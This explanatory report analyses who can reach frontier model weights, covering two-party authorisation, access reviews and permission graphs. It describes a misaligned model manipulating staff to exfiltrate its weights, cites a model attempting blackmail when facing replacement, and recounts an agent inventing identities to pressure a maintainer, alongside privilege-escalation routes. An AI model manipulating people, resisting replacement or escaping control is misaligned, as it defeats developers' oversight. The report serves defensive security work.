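# Mapping formal and informal authority over frontier model weights and infrastructure

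## Why a safety argument needs to know who can reach the weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that determine how an artificial intelligence (AI) model behaves. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, with or without its developer's consent. The companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, therefore keep records of who may read, change, run or release the weights. These records can be incomplete, because the company's systems may allow more than the records list, and an employee with the right expertise or standing may be able to bring about actions that the systems don't permit them to take. Mapping authority over weights means finding out who can act on them in practice and comparing that with the records. This comparison matters most to a developer who wants to argue that no single employee could enable a catastrophe if deceived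 or pressured.

### Weights, checkpoints and the actions that matter

A developer produces weights in a training run, in which many specialised processors adjust these numbers over weeks or months until the model performs well. At intervals the training software saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, which engineers use to restart a run after a fault or to compare versions. Deployment means making a model available for use, either by the developer's own staff (internal deployment) or by customers.

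Developers usually deploy a new model internally weeks or months before releasing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). The paper's example is Claude Mythos Preview, which was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement on 7 April. Staff may also work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters of the public product. The weights that would do the most harm if misused may therefore belong to a model that nobody outside the company has heard of.

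Weights are files stored on drives in data centres that the developer owns or rents from a cloud company. To run the model, software copies them into the memory of the processors, often in several buildings at once. One model therefore exists as many copies: checkpoints, backups, the finished version and whatever the processors hold in memory. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report who can reach the weights of retired models too, if those models remain highly capable.

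Eight actions on these copies and the systems around them matter for safety: reading the weights, copying them, modifying them, running the model, releasing it, stopping it, granting access to others, and switching off the logs. Most of them fit a classification that computer security has used for half a century. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) divides violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification, and unauthorised denial of use. Reading, copying and releasing the weights fall under release of information. So does running the model, because the paper puts unauthorised use of a proprietary program in that category. Modification covers any change to the weights, such as further training that removes safeguards. Stopping a model or a training run is denial of use, but a developer has reason to give many people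 this power, because somebody may have to halt a misbehaving system quickly.

A person can grant access or switch off logging without touching the weights. Granting access lets somebody else act, and switching off logging removes the evidence that anybody did. A list of people who can read the weights will not show who can do either.

Delaney and colleagues group the resulting harms into sabotage of the developer's own AI research, catastrophic misuse of the model by people inside the company, and exfiltration, which means making and distributing an unauthorised copy of the weights. The developer can still intervene in the first two because they happen inside the company, but none of the safeguards it runs apply to a stolen copy.

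### Manipulation as a threat to the weights

A developer that wants to show it has these risks under control can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. It need not be a formal proof. Delaney and colleagues describe a safety case as an assessment that lays out its reasoning so that others can contest it. Legislators have begun to ask for something similar. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and New York's RAISE Act has substantially the same text. Both laws largely let the developer decide what the resulting reports contain.

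The obvious threats for a safety argument to cover are hackers and disloyal staff. Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* that it should also cover the model itself working through the people around it. They suppose that a developer has internally deployed a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues a goal contrary to that of its developers or users. Such a model would have a motive to escape its restrictions. It could look for flaws in software, but it also talks regularly to employees, who hold permissions that it lacks. It might induce one of them to raise its privileges, hand over sensitive information or, in the worst case, carry the weights out directly.

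Dassanayake and colleagues sort the means into incentives (bribes and threats), persuasion and deception. In some of their examples, the employee acts in good faith and would not look like a thief to colleagues or to themselves. An employee might come to believe that the model deserves moral consideration and that the security measures treat it wrongly. A safety researcher might grant the model access to its own weights because the model framed the request as part of a safety evaluation.

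In their safety case scheme, Dassanayake and colleagues split the claim that the model will not exfiltrate its own weights (with a stated limit on the yearly probability) into one claim about technical attacks and another about manipulation. They offer three ways to support the manipulation claim. The inability argument is that the model lacks the skill to manipulate staff successfully. The control argument is that safeguards would stop an attempt before it led to an unacceptable outcome, even if the model had both the skill and the intent. The trustworthiness argument is that the model could succeed but would not try.

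In July 2025, Dassanayake and colleagues thought inability arguments would suffice for the models of the day, though they noted that Claude Opus 4 had attempted blackmail in 84% of simulated scenarios in which it faced replacement. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a case outside simulation. During a cyber security test in July 2026, an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, who had the authority to approve the code but refused.

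The incident is evidence that a model will try to manipulate a person whose approval it needs without being told to, but not that it would succeed against the staff of an AI company. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It observed only a few events and could not establish how well the agent understood that the people were real. But it judged that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier as a backup. A developer would be unwise to assume in its safety argument that every employee will be as alert as that maintainer.

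### The single-employee argument

One kind of control argument avoids that assumption. It grants that manipulation may work and tries to limit what it can achieve. Dassanayake and colleagues come close to it when they remark that tiered access can reduce the risk from a compromised individual. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. An AI system may succeed in manipulating any one employee.
2. Every catastrophic action needs at least two people.
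3. Therefore the manipulation of one employee is not enough to cause a catastrophe.

The single-employee argument is appealing largely because its opening premise needs little proof. Researchers disagree sharply about how persuasive AI systems are in practice. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) asked eight experts to rank five scenarios by risk. The answers were highly mixed, which the researchers attributed largely to different estimates of how well persuasion would work. The single-employee argument doesn't need to settle that dispute, because it assumes that AI could persuade any one employee and depends entirely on the two-person premise.

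The argument covers only the case where the model manipulates one employee. Manipulating two is a real possibility for a system that talks with much of the workforce. If the argument's premises hold, the model's task is still harder, and a second person has a chance to notice.

Two-party authorisation, a rule that an action needs a second person's approval, is a familiar way for developers to make the two-person premise true. Levy and colleagues recommend such rules for transferring weights. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a laboratory that already has them for "especially sensitive assets", along with hardware security keys, limits on the bandwidth that leaves employees' devices, and separation between networks of differing sensitivity. The laboratory's defences are designed to resist unsophisticated insiders but not sophisticated ones. A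 manipulated employee falls between these categories, perhaps as an unsophisticated person acting on sophisticated advice.

A rule for sensitive assets does not establish the premise, however, because the premise covers every catastrophic action, while the rule covers only the routes where someone has implemented it. Suppose that copying weights through the storage system's normal interface takes two approvals, but an engineer who maintains the backup system can restore a checkpoint on her own to any machine she chooses. The premise is then false even if everyone follows the rule.

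The map must be very accurate because the two-person premise is a claim about every person and every catastrophic action. For each such action *a*, let *k*(*a*) be the size of the smallest group of people whose combined access is enough to carry it out, which an analyst can work out from permissions data. The premise states that *k*(*a*) ≥ 2 for every *a*, so a single person who can perform one of the actions alone refutes it. A company with 2,000 employees and eight actions of concern has 16,000 pairs of person and action, and the premise is true only if no pair contains a person who can perform the action alone. A map that was right about 99.9% of the pairs would still be wrong about 16, and any of those 16 could be a pair that refutes the premise.

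Leaving a permission off the map is therefore a more serious error than listing one that somebody no longer has. An outdated entry makes the developer worry about a danger that does not exist, whereas an omission may leave the safety case resting on a falsehood. Ordinary work will not reveal the omission because, as Saltzer and Schroeder observed, normal use rarely includes attempts at improper access. The two-person premise is an example of what they called a "negative kind of requirement", the prevention of all unauthorised use, which is hard to prove because one must show that every possible threat has been anticipated.

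They also showed why reading a list of permissions is not enough to determine who can access a file. To find out whether a user named O'Hara has any way to access file X, an analyst must check whether he has permission to open it, then whether he can change the list of people who have permission, then whether he can change who may change that list, and so on. Similarly, an employee who is not on any list of people allowed to read the weights may be able to add herself to one.

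### What was intended, what was written and what is possible

The O'Hara question concerns one way a system can depart from its owner's intentions. *A Risk Management Approach to the "Insider Threat"* (Bishop, Engle and colleagues, 2010) adopts the Unifying Policy Hierarchy to give a fuller account of such departures. The hierarchy has four levels, though the last is, strictly speaking, a description of what users can do rather than a policy. The paper illustrates the levels with a company that wants to cut off employees' access when they leave.

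| Level | What it describes | The departing employee |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle Policy | What the organisation ideally intends, including the purpose of an action | Loses all access to company systems |
| Feasible Policy | What a computer system could enforce | Loses use of the primary account once the personnel department sends notice |
| Configured Policy | What the settings of the particular system allow | Can no longer use the account's password or remote login |
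| Run-Time Instantiation | What is possible on the system, including through flaws | Can still get in through a faulty web server |

Something can go wrong at every step. The personnel department may send its notice late. The employee may know of another account. A program she set up earlier may keep emailing her company data every evening after her password stops working. Each step in the table looks like a faithful translation of the one above it, yet the employee who was supposed to lose all access can still get company data.

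Bishop and colleagues use these gaps to define "insider", a word other writers had tied to employment, knowledge or a position inside the security perimeter. Under their definition, a person is an insider if the person's rights at one level, *P*<sub>L</sub>, differ from those at another, *P*<sub>H</sub>. An insider attack occurs when the person uses a right that exists in *P*<sub>L</sub> but not in *P*<sub>H</sub>. The definition does not require malice, and Bishop and colleagues add that most people who meet it pose little or no threat. Both a spy and an employee who acts in good faith on a model's deceptive advice can meet it.

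Two of the gaps they describe matter for the single-employee argument, and the first concerns purpose. In another of their examples, an organisation allows a statistician named Mary to read patient records only to compile health statistics. A computer cannot check her reason, so the rule it can enforce is only that the account "mary" may read the records. Likewise, a storage system can detect that an engineer is copying a checkpoint, but not whether she is moving it to a new cluster or has been talked into sending it elsewhere. If her job requires the copying, tighter settings cannot close this gap, but a second approver can narrow it by asking what the copy is for. Saltzer and Schroeder called rules of this sort, which leave room for human judgement about the need for access, "prescripts".

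The other gap is between a person and an account. The computer restricts the account, so anyone who gets into Mary's account can act as Mary. Approvals from two accounts therefore don't always come from two people. The agent in the AISI incident ran several identities at once, and a check that only counted accounts would have counted them as several supporters.

### Four layers of authority

Authority over weights is easiest to understand in four layers, which resemble those of Bishop and colleagues but don't match them exactly. The first two are easy to inspect. The documented map is the developer's own record of which principals (people, accounts or programs that can act on a system) may do what to weights, training runs and deployment. Configured access is the set of permissions that the systems' settings grant directly, whatever the documents say, and it corresponds closely to Bishop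 and colleagues' Configured Policy.

Effective access is everything a principal can reach from its configured access, including by changing permissions, editing automated processes or using other accounts. It overlaps with the Run-Time Instantiation, but Bishop and colleagues stress software flaws at that level, whereas effective access can exceed configured access without any flaw, through a series of steps that the system permits individually. The O'Hara question is about this layer.

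Informal authority is the power to make an action happen without holding the permission for it, through know-how, influence, seniority or custom. It has no level of its own in the hierarchy. Bishop and colleagues treat knowledge as a form of access, and consider trust relevant only when it leads someone to grant access or share knowledge. That approach suits an analysis of computer systems. For the single-employee argument, it is safer to keep informal authority separate, because it will not appear in any export of permissions.

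The four can differ for one person, as they do for an invented engineer, Ines. The documented map allows her only to run a new model to test it. The settings also let her edit the script that launches the tests, but nobody entered this permission in the map. The script runs under a service account (an account used by software rather than a person) that can read the weights. Ines could add a line to the script that copies the weights to a place she chooses, so her effective access includes copying, even though she has no permission to open the files. The two-party rule would not apply, because it covers people who request a copy, not the service account.

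Ines also designed the company's release procedure. She has neither the permission nor the technical means to release a model, but the two colleagues who must approve a release have always followed her recommendation. If a model deceived Ines about its readiness, both of them would probably approve it. The release would then have the two required approvals, but both would rest only on Ines's judgement. The two-person premise therefore has to mean two people who each decide for themselves, and whether they do depends on the staff and can't be determined from the access settings.

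## The documented map and how it is reviewed

Ines could copy the weights through a test script, but the documented map did not show this because nobody had entered her permission to edit that script. Whether a developer catches such a gap depends on how it builds the map and later checks it.

### From an inventory to a list of names

The developer starts by listing every copy of the weights. RAND, a US research organisation, recommends a central inventory of the machine-learning models in production. An inventory limited to production models would omit the copies that may matter most, such as unreleased models, checkpoints from the current training run and versions without safety filters. RAND also recommends regular backups of the weights, and each backup is another copy with its own location and administrators. A useful entry therefore records which model the copy belongs to, where it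 is, who runs the machines and whether the copy has the public product's safeguards.

The list should next include the systems that control the copies, because the engineers who administer them can decide who opens a weights file, even if they never open one themselves. If the developer encrypts its stored weights, as RAND advises, a copy is useless without the key, so the list should include the system that issues keys. It should also include the identity system, which records who belongs to which group; the software that assigns work to the processors; the repositories that hold the code for training and release; and the logging system.

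For each copy and system, the developer then goes through the eight sensitive actions and names the principals allowed to take them. Every entry also needs an accountable owner, a reason and an expiry date. The reason lets reviewers judge later whether the access is still necessary, and the expiry date keeps it from lasting until somebody remembers to remove it. The map should also include people who approve other people's requests, even if they have no access themselves. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* includes among the assets to protect all privileged operators whose access and decisions directly influence a system's security, and approvers' decisions have that influence.

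An extract from the map of Ines's invented employer might look like this:

| Copy or system | Action | Principals allowed | Owner | Reason | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints of the current run | Read | Four training engineers, each with a second person's approval | Head of training | Find faults and restart the run | 8 hours after approval |
| Checkpoints of the current run | Modify | Service account of the training software | Head of training | Carry out the run | End of the run |
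| Backup store | Copy | Two storage engineers | Head of infrastructure | Restore data after a failure | 31 December |
| Finished model, test cluster | Run | Ines and five other testers | Head of testing | Tests before release | 15 November |
| Finished model, public service | Release | Two release managers, acting together | Head of product | Planned releases | 31 December |
| Training cluster | Stop | Any engineer on call | Head of infrastructure | Halt a misbehaving run | End of shift |
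| Identity system | Grant access | Two administrators, each with a second person's approval | Head of security | Staff who join, move or leave | 31 December |
| Logging system | Switch off logs | One administrator, with a second person's approval | Head of security | Maintenance | 4 hours after approval |

This map is enough to refute the two-person premise, because it shows that either storage engineer can copy the weights alone. Anyone who reads down the third column will find that problem, and the developer can fix it by adding an approval step. The column also shows that any engineer on call can stop a training run alone. The developer probably wants that, but it then has to explain in its safety case why stopping a run could not itself be catastrophic. Ines's script has no row, so nobody could find it by reading the table.

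A company with thousands of employees can't keep a row for every person, so it grants access to roles, as RAND recommends. A role such as "training engineer" may carry dozens of permissions. Roles make the map shorter but easier to misread, because an administrator who adds someone to a role gives that person all of its permissions without changing any row. The map therefore has to include each role's membership list, with an owner and an expiry date for each membership.

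### What developers publish about their controls

A full map would help an attacker choose whom to deceive, so outsiders have to rely on what developers publish about their controls. Anthropic has described one control, two-party authorisation, several times since 2023, and the descriptions differ in scope.

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) argued that two-party control should apply to all systems involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models. Nobody would have persistent access to critical production environments. Staff would instead ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business justification. According to Anthropic's policy log (2026), in October 2024 the company planned to remove persistent high-privilege access to the weights by combining these approvals with mandatory review of production code. It also planned research tools that would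 let staff work without direct access to the weights, which would reduce the number of people who need supervising.

By May 2025 the control applied to weight access. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and obtain a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. The control was one of more than 100 the company introduced for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that might help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction.

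Anthropic claimed only that the compromise of any one user account becomes less likely to expose the weights. The two-person premise is stronger, since it rules out exposure through any one person and also covers the other sensitive actions. For repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure, Anthropic required additional reviews on some changes, cryptographic signatures on all of them, and a named team to own the critical paths. It also used Claude to help review routine changes. These measures provide a good deal of protection, but less than the 2023 proposal's two-party control of every system. The company also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its remaining tasks. Exceptions let people skip the rule, so a map that omits them would overstate how many people the rule restrains.

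Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. Under the version in force since 8 July 2026, the company will maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. It also plans to collect logs of all critical AI-development activities in one place and have AI analyse them, partly to look for concerning behaviour by human or AI insiders. Such logs could show who uses an access right in practice, which a list of permissions cannot.

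The same policy makes a recommendation close to the single-employee argument. It says that once AI can automate AI research, a developer should make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with maximal access will not be significantly enabled to cause catastrophic harm. The necessary controls would have to extend to the company's chief executive and its most privileged technical staff. The argument, if supported, would also apply to most cases of manipulation, because a deceived employee has no more access than a malicious one. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following such recommendations unilaterally.

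The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe the mitigations in place, discuss how effective they are and note important departures from the previous report. Anthropic could meet these requirements without disclosing how many people can request the weights or how many exceptions are open. An outsider would need both numbers to judge a claim about individual employees.

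Less detail of this kind is available from other developers. According to the survey of sources in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all commit in their safety frameworks to raising security requirements as models become more capable and to protecting against internal and external adversaries. The survey's fullest list of controls on internal access comes from Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not design those controls to stop sophisticated insiders or nation-state attackers.

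### Who counts as an insider

The policy that applied when the ASL-3 protections took effect, which Anthropic quotes in its 2025 report, distinguishes basic from sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process model weights, rather than by their skill. A basic insider has neither persistent nor time-limited access. A sophisticated insider has persistent access or can request time-limited access. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders and placed sophisticated ones outside the scope of the ASL-3 security standard.

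Anthropic recorded this new exclusion on 14 May 2025 as a minor revision to a footnote. Before then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". When Anthropic announced the ASL-3 protections later that month, it promised further work on mitigating more sophisticated insider threats.

These definitions matter for manipulation because they don't depend on intent or ability. An honest engineer with no hacking skill is a sophisticated insider if she can submit a request through the two-party system, and she would be an obvious target for a model trying to get its weights copied. The single-employee argument depends on what such people can do alone, and the 2025 standard included no guarantee about them. Two-party control still constrains them, but the developer would need evidence beyond compliance with the standard to show that it constrains them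 enough.

The developer also can't apply the definitions without a good map. According to her entry in the table, Ines only runs a model for testing, but her effective access lets her copy the weights. The number of sophisticated insiders a company counts depends on whether it uses the table entries or effective access.

The exclusion also led to a public dispute about the staff of cloud companies. Anthropic's models run in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A critic outside the company pointed out that the policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and that such a team at a cloud company could get physical access to the machines with an executive's backing. The critic believed a competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights, and concluded that Anthropic was probably in breach of its own policy. The conclusion fails if the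 cloud companies' staff count as sophisticated insiders, but the critic estimated that the exclusion would then cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, rather than the 50 to 100 that readers of the policy had assumed.

One Anthropic employee replied that the scenario fell outside the policy after the May 2025 change. The employee later explained that "sophisticated insiders" had seemed to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and was unsure why the policy instead mentioned systems that process the weights. On this narrower reading, a data-centre technician who can touch the machines but isn't authorised to use the weights is still in scope. The employee had the impression that the weights were highly protected against such people, but had not followed all the details of how the company vetted its partners' controls.

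A second employee, who worked on security, said that the ASL-3 protections covered cloud environments like any other. Another participant cited Amazon's Nitro system, which is designed to prevent Amazon's own operators from accessing customer data, and an outside security firm's favourable review of it. The critic answered that attackers with physical access have a long record of defeating such hardware, and that Anthropic itself had published a paper on protections that most data centres did not yet have. The participants did not reach agreement.

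Both sides had a point. Physical proximity to a server does not amount to access to its data, but a safety case should not rest on a policy that leaves readers unsure whether thousands of people are in scope. A developer can avoid this problem in its own map by listing the cloud company's principals by what they can do. The map would have separate entries for a technician who can open a rack, an administrator who can move a customer's virtual machine, and an executive who can order either of them to act. Each entry would include the evidence for any barrier between that person and the weights. Anthropic already requires its partners to operate controls such as role-based access, audit logs, insider-threat protections and approval for access to model deployments, and records from those controls could supply part of the evidence.

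### Who keeps the access rules up to date

A map records the rules at one moment, and somebody has to decide what those rules should be as models, staff and cloud contracts change. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* found that public documents do not name this person. The paper used System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, a safety engineering method that takes an early description of a system and checks whether every control is complete. A complete control has somebody to carry it out, something to act on, and feedback about whether it worked.

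AI developers do not publish the kind of description the method needs, so the researchers wrote one for a generic developer from published safety frameworks, risk reports, system cards and enacted law. The resulting model of the developer's controls had 21 rows, and checking it revealed about 50 separate problems of completeness or consistency. Most public detail concerned enforcement and monitoring, such as access controls and code review. The documents contained much less detail about who sets the policies that these mechanisms enforce.

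Four actions had no named executor at all:

- stewardship of access policy
- assessment of catastrophic risk, with quarterly summaries
- the authority to pause, restrict or reroute a model's use
- incident reporting

The researchers caution that a company may have assigned these jobs without saying so publicly. They also assumed that practices universal in the industry were present even where the documents did not mention them, which keeps trivial omissions out of the count. Another team could plausibly have drawn a different model from the same sources and found different gaps. The 50 items are therefore questions for a developer to answer, and they don't measure how well any company is run.

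The missing steward matters because exceptions add up. Suppose a hundred teams each make a reasonable request for slightly wider access. Code review is the only later check the researchers found in the public documents, and it would cover each change separately. Nobody would be responsible for checking what the hundred changes allow together. In a second analysis, the researchers describe how such drift could happen as permission exceptions accumulate, teams switch off monitoring rules that never catch anything, and review requirements stay the same while the volume of code grows. Pressure for productivity would drive all three, so several safeguards would weaken together. The researchers worked from documents and did not observe a developer at work, and they have not confirmed that the drift happens.

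They also noticed that the public documents name somebody who may widen a model's deployment before a full audit, but nobody who may narrow it. In the table above, the entry for stopping a training run names the engineers on call. A developer that followed the pattern in the public documents would have to leave the equivalent entry blank for a model already in use.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* proposes that developers report the number and age of their permission exceptions, among other things, as evidence that their controls are still working. Developers could publish aggregated figures and give the full data to an auditor bound to confidentiality. A developer whose map lists an owner and an expiry date for every entry could produce these figures in minutes.

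### Going through a privileged access review

An access review checks whether each person who holds privileged access still needs it. The usual reference is Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards institute NIST. Each control has a code, in which AC stands for access control and PS for personnel security. NIST is now writing overlays, which are adapted selections of these controls, for AI systems and components such as model weights. A review of the map above has six steps.

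1. The reviewer exports the current accounts, roles and permissions from the systems and compares them with the map. Control AC-2, on account management, calls for a record of authorised users and their privileges, and for a review of accounts at an interval that the organisation chooses. The comparison has to start from the systems, because a reviewer who starts from the map will never come across a permission that nobody entered.
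2. The reviewer matches every account to a current employee, using personnel records. Accounts without human owners go to the team that answers for them. PS-4 covers staff who leave and PS-5 covers staff who change jobs. Job changes are easier to miss, since the person still works at the company and the account is still active.
3. The reviewer sends each entry to its owner, together with the recorded reason, the expiry date and the date of last use. The owner should understand the work and should not be the person who holds the access, in keeping with the separation of duties in AC-5.
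4. The owner keeps the access, narrows it or removes it. AC-6, on least privilege, has an enhancement numbered AC-6(7) that covers this decision: the organisation reviews privileges to confirm the need for them, and reassigns or removes those it cannot justify.
5. An administrator carries out the removals, and the reviewer exports the permissions again to confirm that they took effect. If the administrator deletes an entry from the map but not from the system, the map becomes wrong in the dangerous direction.
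6. The reviewer gives every remaining exception a new expiry date, and reports the number and age of exceptions to whoever is responsible for access policy.

A review like this would have found Ines's permission at the first step, because it would have appeared in the export but not on the map. The reviewer might still have approved it. It would have been listed as "edit test script", and only somebody who knew which service account runs the script would have connected it with the weights. Reviewers judge permissions one at a time in an access review, so they often miss routes made of several permissions that look harmless individually.

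Two recent standards adapt the NIST catalogue to frontier AI. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) sets out 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insider threats. The controls address 31 attack methods that the researchers considered highly feasible, and RAND designed them for developers to introduce gradually over six to 12 months.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is meant to protect against the most capable state attackers. Its first version, issued in March and updated in June, has only 43 controls because it concentrates on the facilities, hardware and workforce that a developer has to plan years ahead to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Under the standard, systems with direct access to the protected weights sit in isolated "weight enclaves", which should shorten the documented map because fewer administrators could access a copy of the weights.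 The threat model includes misaligned AI models as a distinct form of insider threat.

SL3 is the more useful of the two for a developer that wants to improve its access reviews this year. But complying with an access review control shows only that reviews take place. The developer has to use its own data to determine how much unjustified access they find.

### Temporary access and approval by habit

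A developer can rely less on reviews by granting access only when somebody needs it and letting it expire within hours. Anthropic's two-party system works this way. Engineers hold the right to request access but only occasionally hold access itself, so reviewers have less to revoke. The right to request access is also a permission, so the map should list it separately with its own expiry date.

Temporary access moves the burden from reviewers to approvers. Suppose 40 engineers each need the weights twice a week. Their approvers receive 80 requests a week, or more than 4,000 a year. If one request in a thousand is improper, the approvers will see about four improper requests a year among thousands of proper ones. People in this position tend to approve by habit, because they recognise the colleague's name, the reason resembles last week's, and a refusal would delay somebody's work.

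The written justification can make the approver's review less independent. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes a code reviewer who reads the author's explanation before or alongside the code, and then confirms the stated intent without judging the code independently. The researchers argue that even a careful reviewer with plenty of time is subject to this effect. An approver who reads an engineer's justification is in much the same position. If a model has deceived the engineer, the justification will be sincere and may be very well argued, and both approvals would then rest on the same deception.

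Several changes make the second approval more independent. The approver can check the request itself (which copy, how much data, which destination) before reading the reason for it. The system can choose the approver, so that a requester can't always turn to the same friendly colleague. NIST's guidance on dual authorisation, AC-3(2), suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder, and rotation should also make approval less habitual. The developer can test approvers by sending them harmless requests that they ought to refuse and counting the refusals. Longer access periods would cut the number of requests, but each mistaken approval would also last longer.

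Organisations also need an alternative to ordinary approval for emergencies, when the approval system is down or a second person can't be reached in time. Many keep emergency accounts, often called break-glass accounts, with broad powers and credentials that are locked away until needed. AC-2(2) calls for temporary and emergency accounts to be disabled automatically after a set period. It is also good practice to alert the security team whenever someone uses one, and to review afterwards everything done with it.

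An alert is not enough for the single-employee argument. If one person can open an emergency account that can copy the weights, the smallest sufficient group for copying is one, even if opening the account triggers an alert. The alert may help the developer respond, but the developer can't recall copied weights. A deceptive model could also invent the emergency, for example by convincing an engineer that a checkpoint will be lost unless she moves it tonight.

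The developer can separate the power to stop a model from the power to copy or release its weights. Stopping a model may be urgent enough for one person to do alone, and NIST's guidance on dual authorisation warns about situations where safety requires an immediate response. It is hard to think of an emergency in which one person must copy or release weights without help. An emergency account that one person can open should therefore be able to stop systems and little else, while credentials that reach the weights can be split between two people so that neither can use them alone.

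### How much stale access remains

Some access has to stay permanent for practical reasons, and some of it will go stale, meaning that the permission still works but the reason for it is gone. The map may list stale access correctly, but that access still adds people whom a model could gain by deceiving, with no benefit to the developer.

Even if each access review removes every unjustified grant, more build up before the next one. Suppose that 10 grants a week lose their justification and that the developer reviews access every 13 weeks. The number of unjustified grants rises steadily from zero just after a review to 130 just before the next, for an average of 65.

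Real reviews miss some. Let *g* be the number of grants that go stale each week, *T* the number of weeks between reviews and *c* the share of stale grants that a review catches. In the long run, the number *R* left over after each review settles at the level where the review removes as many grants as have gone stale since the last one:

*R* = (1 − *c*)(*R* + *gT*), so *R* = *gT*(1 − *c*)/*c*

The average is this remainder plus half of the *gT* grants that go stale between reviews:

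average = *gT*(1/*c* − 1/2)

With *g* = 10, *T* = 13 and *c* = 0.8, the remainder is 32.5 and the average is 97.5. Missing a fifth of the stale grants therefore increases the average by half.

| Weeks between reviews | Share caught | Average number of stale grants |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 100% | 65 |
| 13 | 80% | 98 |
| 13 | 50% | 195 |
| 4 | 80% | 30 |
| 4 | 50% | 60 |

Reviews every four weeks that catch only half of the stale grants do slightly better than perfect quarterly reviews. This favours short, frequent reviews, unless the extra reviews make owners so careless that they catch less than about 47% of stale grants. Automatic expiry does better still. If 10 grants went stale each week and every grant lapsed after eight hours, there would be fewer than one stale grant at a time on average.

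The formula assumes that a grant missed in one review has the same chance as any other of being caught in the next. That is unlikely, because the same owner will see the same entry and probably approve it for the same reason. In the worst case, owners never question one fifth of stale grants. Two grants a week then become permanent, or 104 a year, and the total never levels off. More frequent reviews by the same people would not catch these grants. The developer would have to give the entries to a different reviewer, or let them expire and see who asks for them back.

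## Working out who can reach the weights from configured permissions

Even an up-to-date list of permissions understates how many people can reach the weights, because some permissions let their holders grant new ones. An administrator who can edit the membership of the group allowed to read checkpoints can add herself to it, and anyone who can edit the group's role, or the rules that define that role, can gain access in a similar way. To find all these people, an analyst has to follow permissions from one system to the next and work out what access each person could gain.

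### Permissions that create other permissions

*CloudLens* (2024), a method for finding weaknesses in cloud systems, distinguishes ordinary permissions from permissions that create others. It writes an ordinary permission as a triple, ⟨id1, perm, id2⟩, which means that id1 may do perm to id2. It writes a permission that creates others with a fourth part, as ⟨id, id1, perm, id2⟩, which means that id can add the triple to the system. An example of the second kind is AttachGroupPolicy in Amazon Web Services (AWS). Its holder can attach a new policy to a group, which gives every member whatever the policy grants.

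Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *TAC*, searched the documentation for all 14,000-plus AWS operations and found five ways to gain permissions. For each, they wrote templates listing which operations can pass permissions from one type of principal to another.

| Way of gaining permissions | Example at an AI developer | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Request | An engineer attaches a policy that allows reading checkpoints to her own account | 15 |
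| Delegation | An engineer uses a deployment tool to give another program a role that can read checkpoints | 149 |
| Inheritance | An administrator adds himself to the readers' group | 6 |
| Code execution | A tester edits a script that runs under an account with access to the weights | 42 |
| Credential takeover | A support administrator resets a colleague's password and logs in as her | 7 |

Delegation and code execution account for 191 of the 219 templates, and in both the person works through another program or account. Group membership, which most people would check first, falls under the category with the fewest templates. Hu and colleagues examined four existing detection methods and found that none fully covered any of the five categories. A developer that finds nothing with one of these methods has therefore ruled out only some of the possible routes.

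Hu and colleagues use a simplified version of the 2019 data breach at the US bank Capital One as an example. The attacker controlled an AWS server whose role had permission to assume another role that could read the bank's storage. The breach exposed more than 100 million customer records. In the simplified version, the server's own role has no permission to read the data.

### Building the access graph

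An access graph is a diagram of principals and resources, with an arrow for every step the systems permit.

1. Export the settings from every system that stores, runs or controls a copy of the weights, including the identity system, the code repositories and the system that issues encryption keys.
2. Draw a point for each person, account, group, role, script and copy of the weights. Personnel records connect accounts to people.
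3. Draw an arrow for each permitted step, such as "belongs to", "can edit", "runs as", "can reset the password of" or "can read".
4. Give each principal the permissions of everything it can act through.
5. Check whether the new permissions allow further steps, add arrows for those, and go back to the previous step. Stop when a full round adds nothing.

Let *A*(*x*) be the permissions that principal *x* has so far. Each round replaces it with

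*A*′(*x*) = *A*(*x*) ∪ *A*(*y*₁) ∪ *A*(*y*₂) ∪ …

where *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the principals that *x* can act through. Because the graph contains a limited number of principals and permissions, and a round never removes any, the process has to end. Hu and colleagues use the same kind of repeated calculation on AWS settings.

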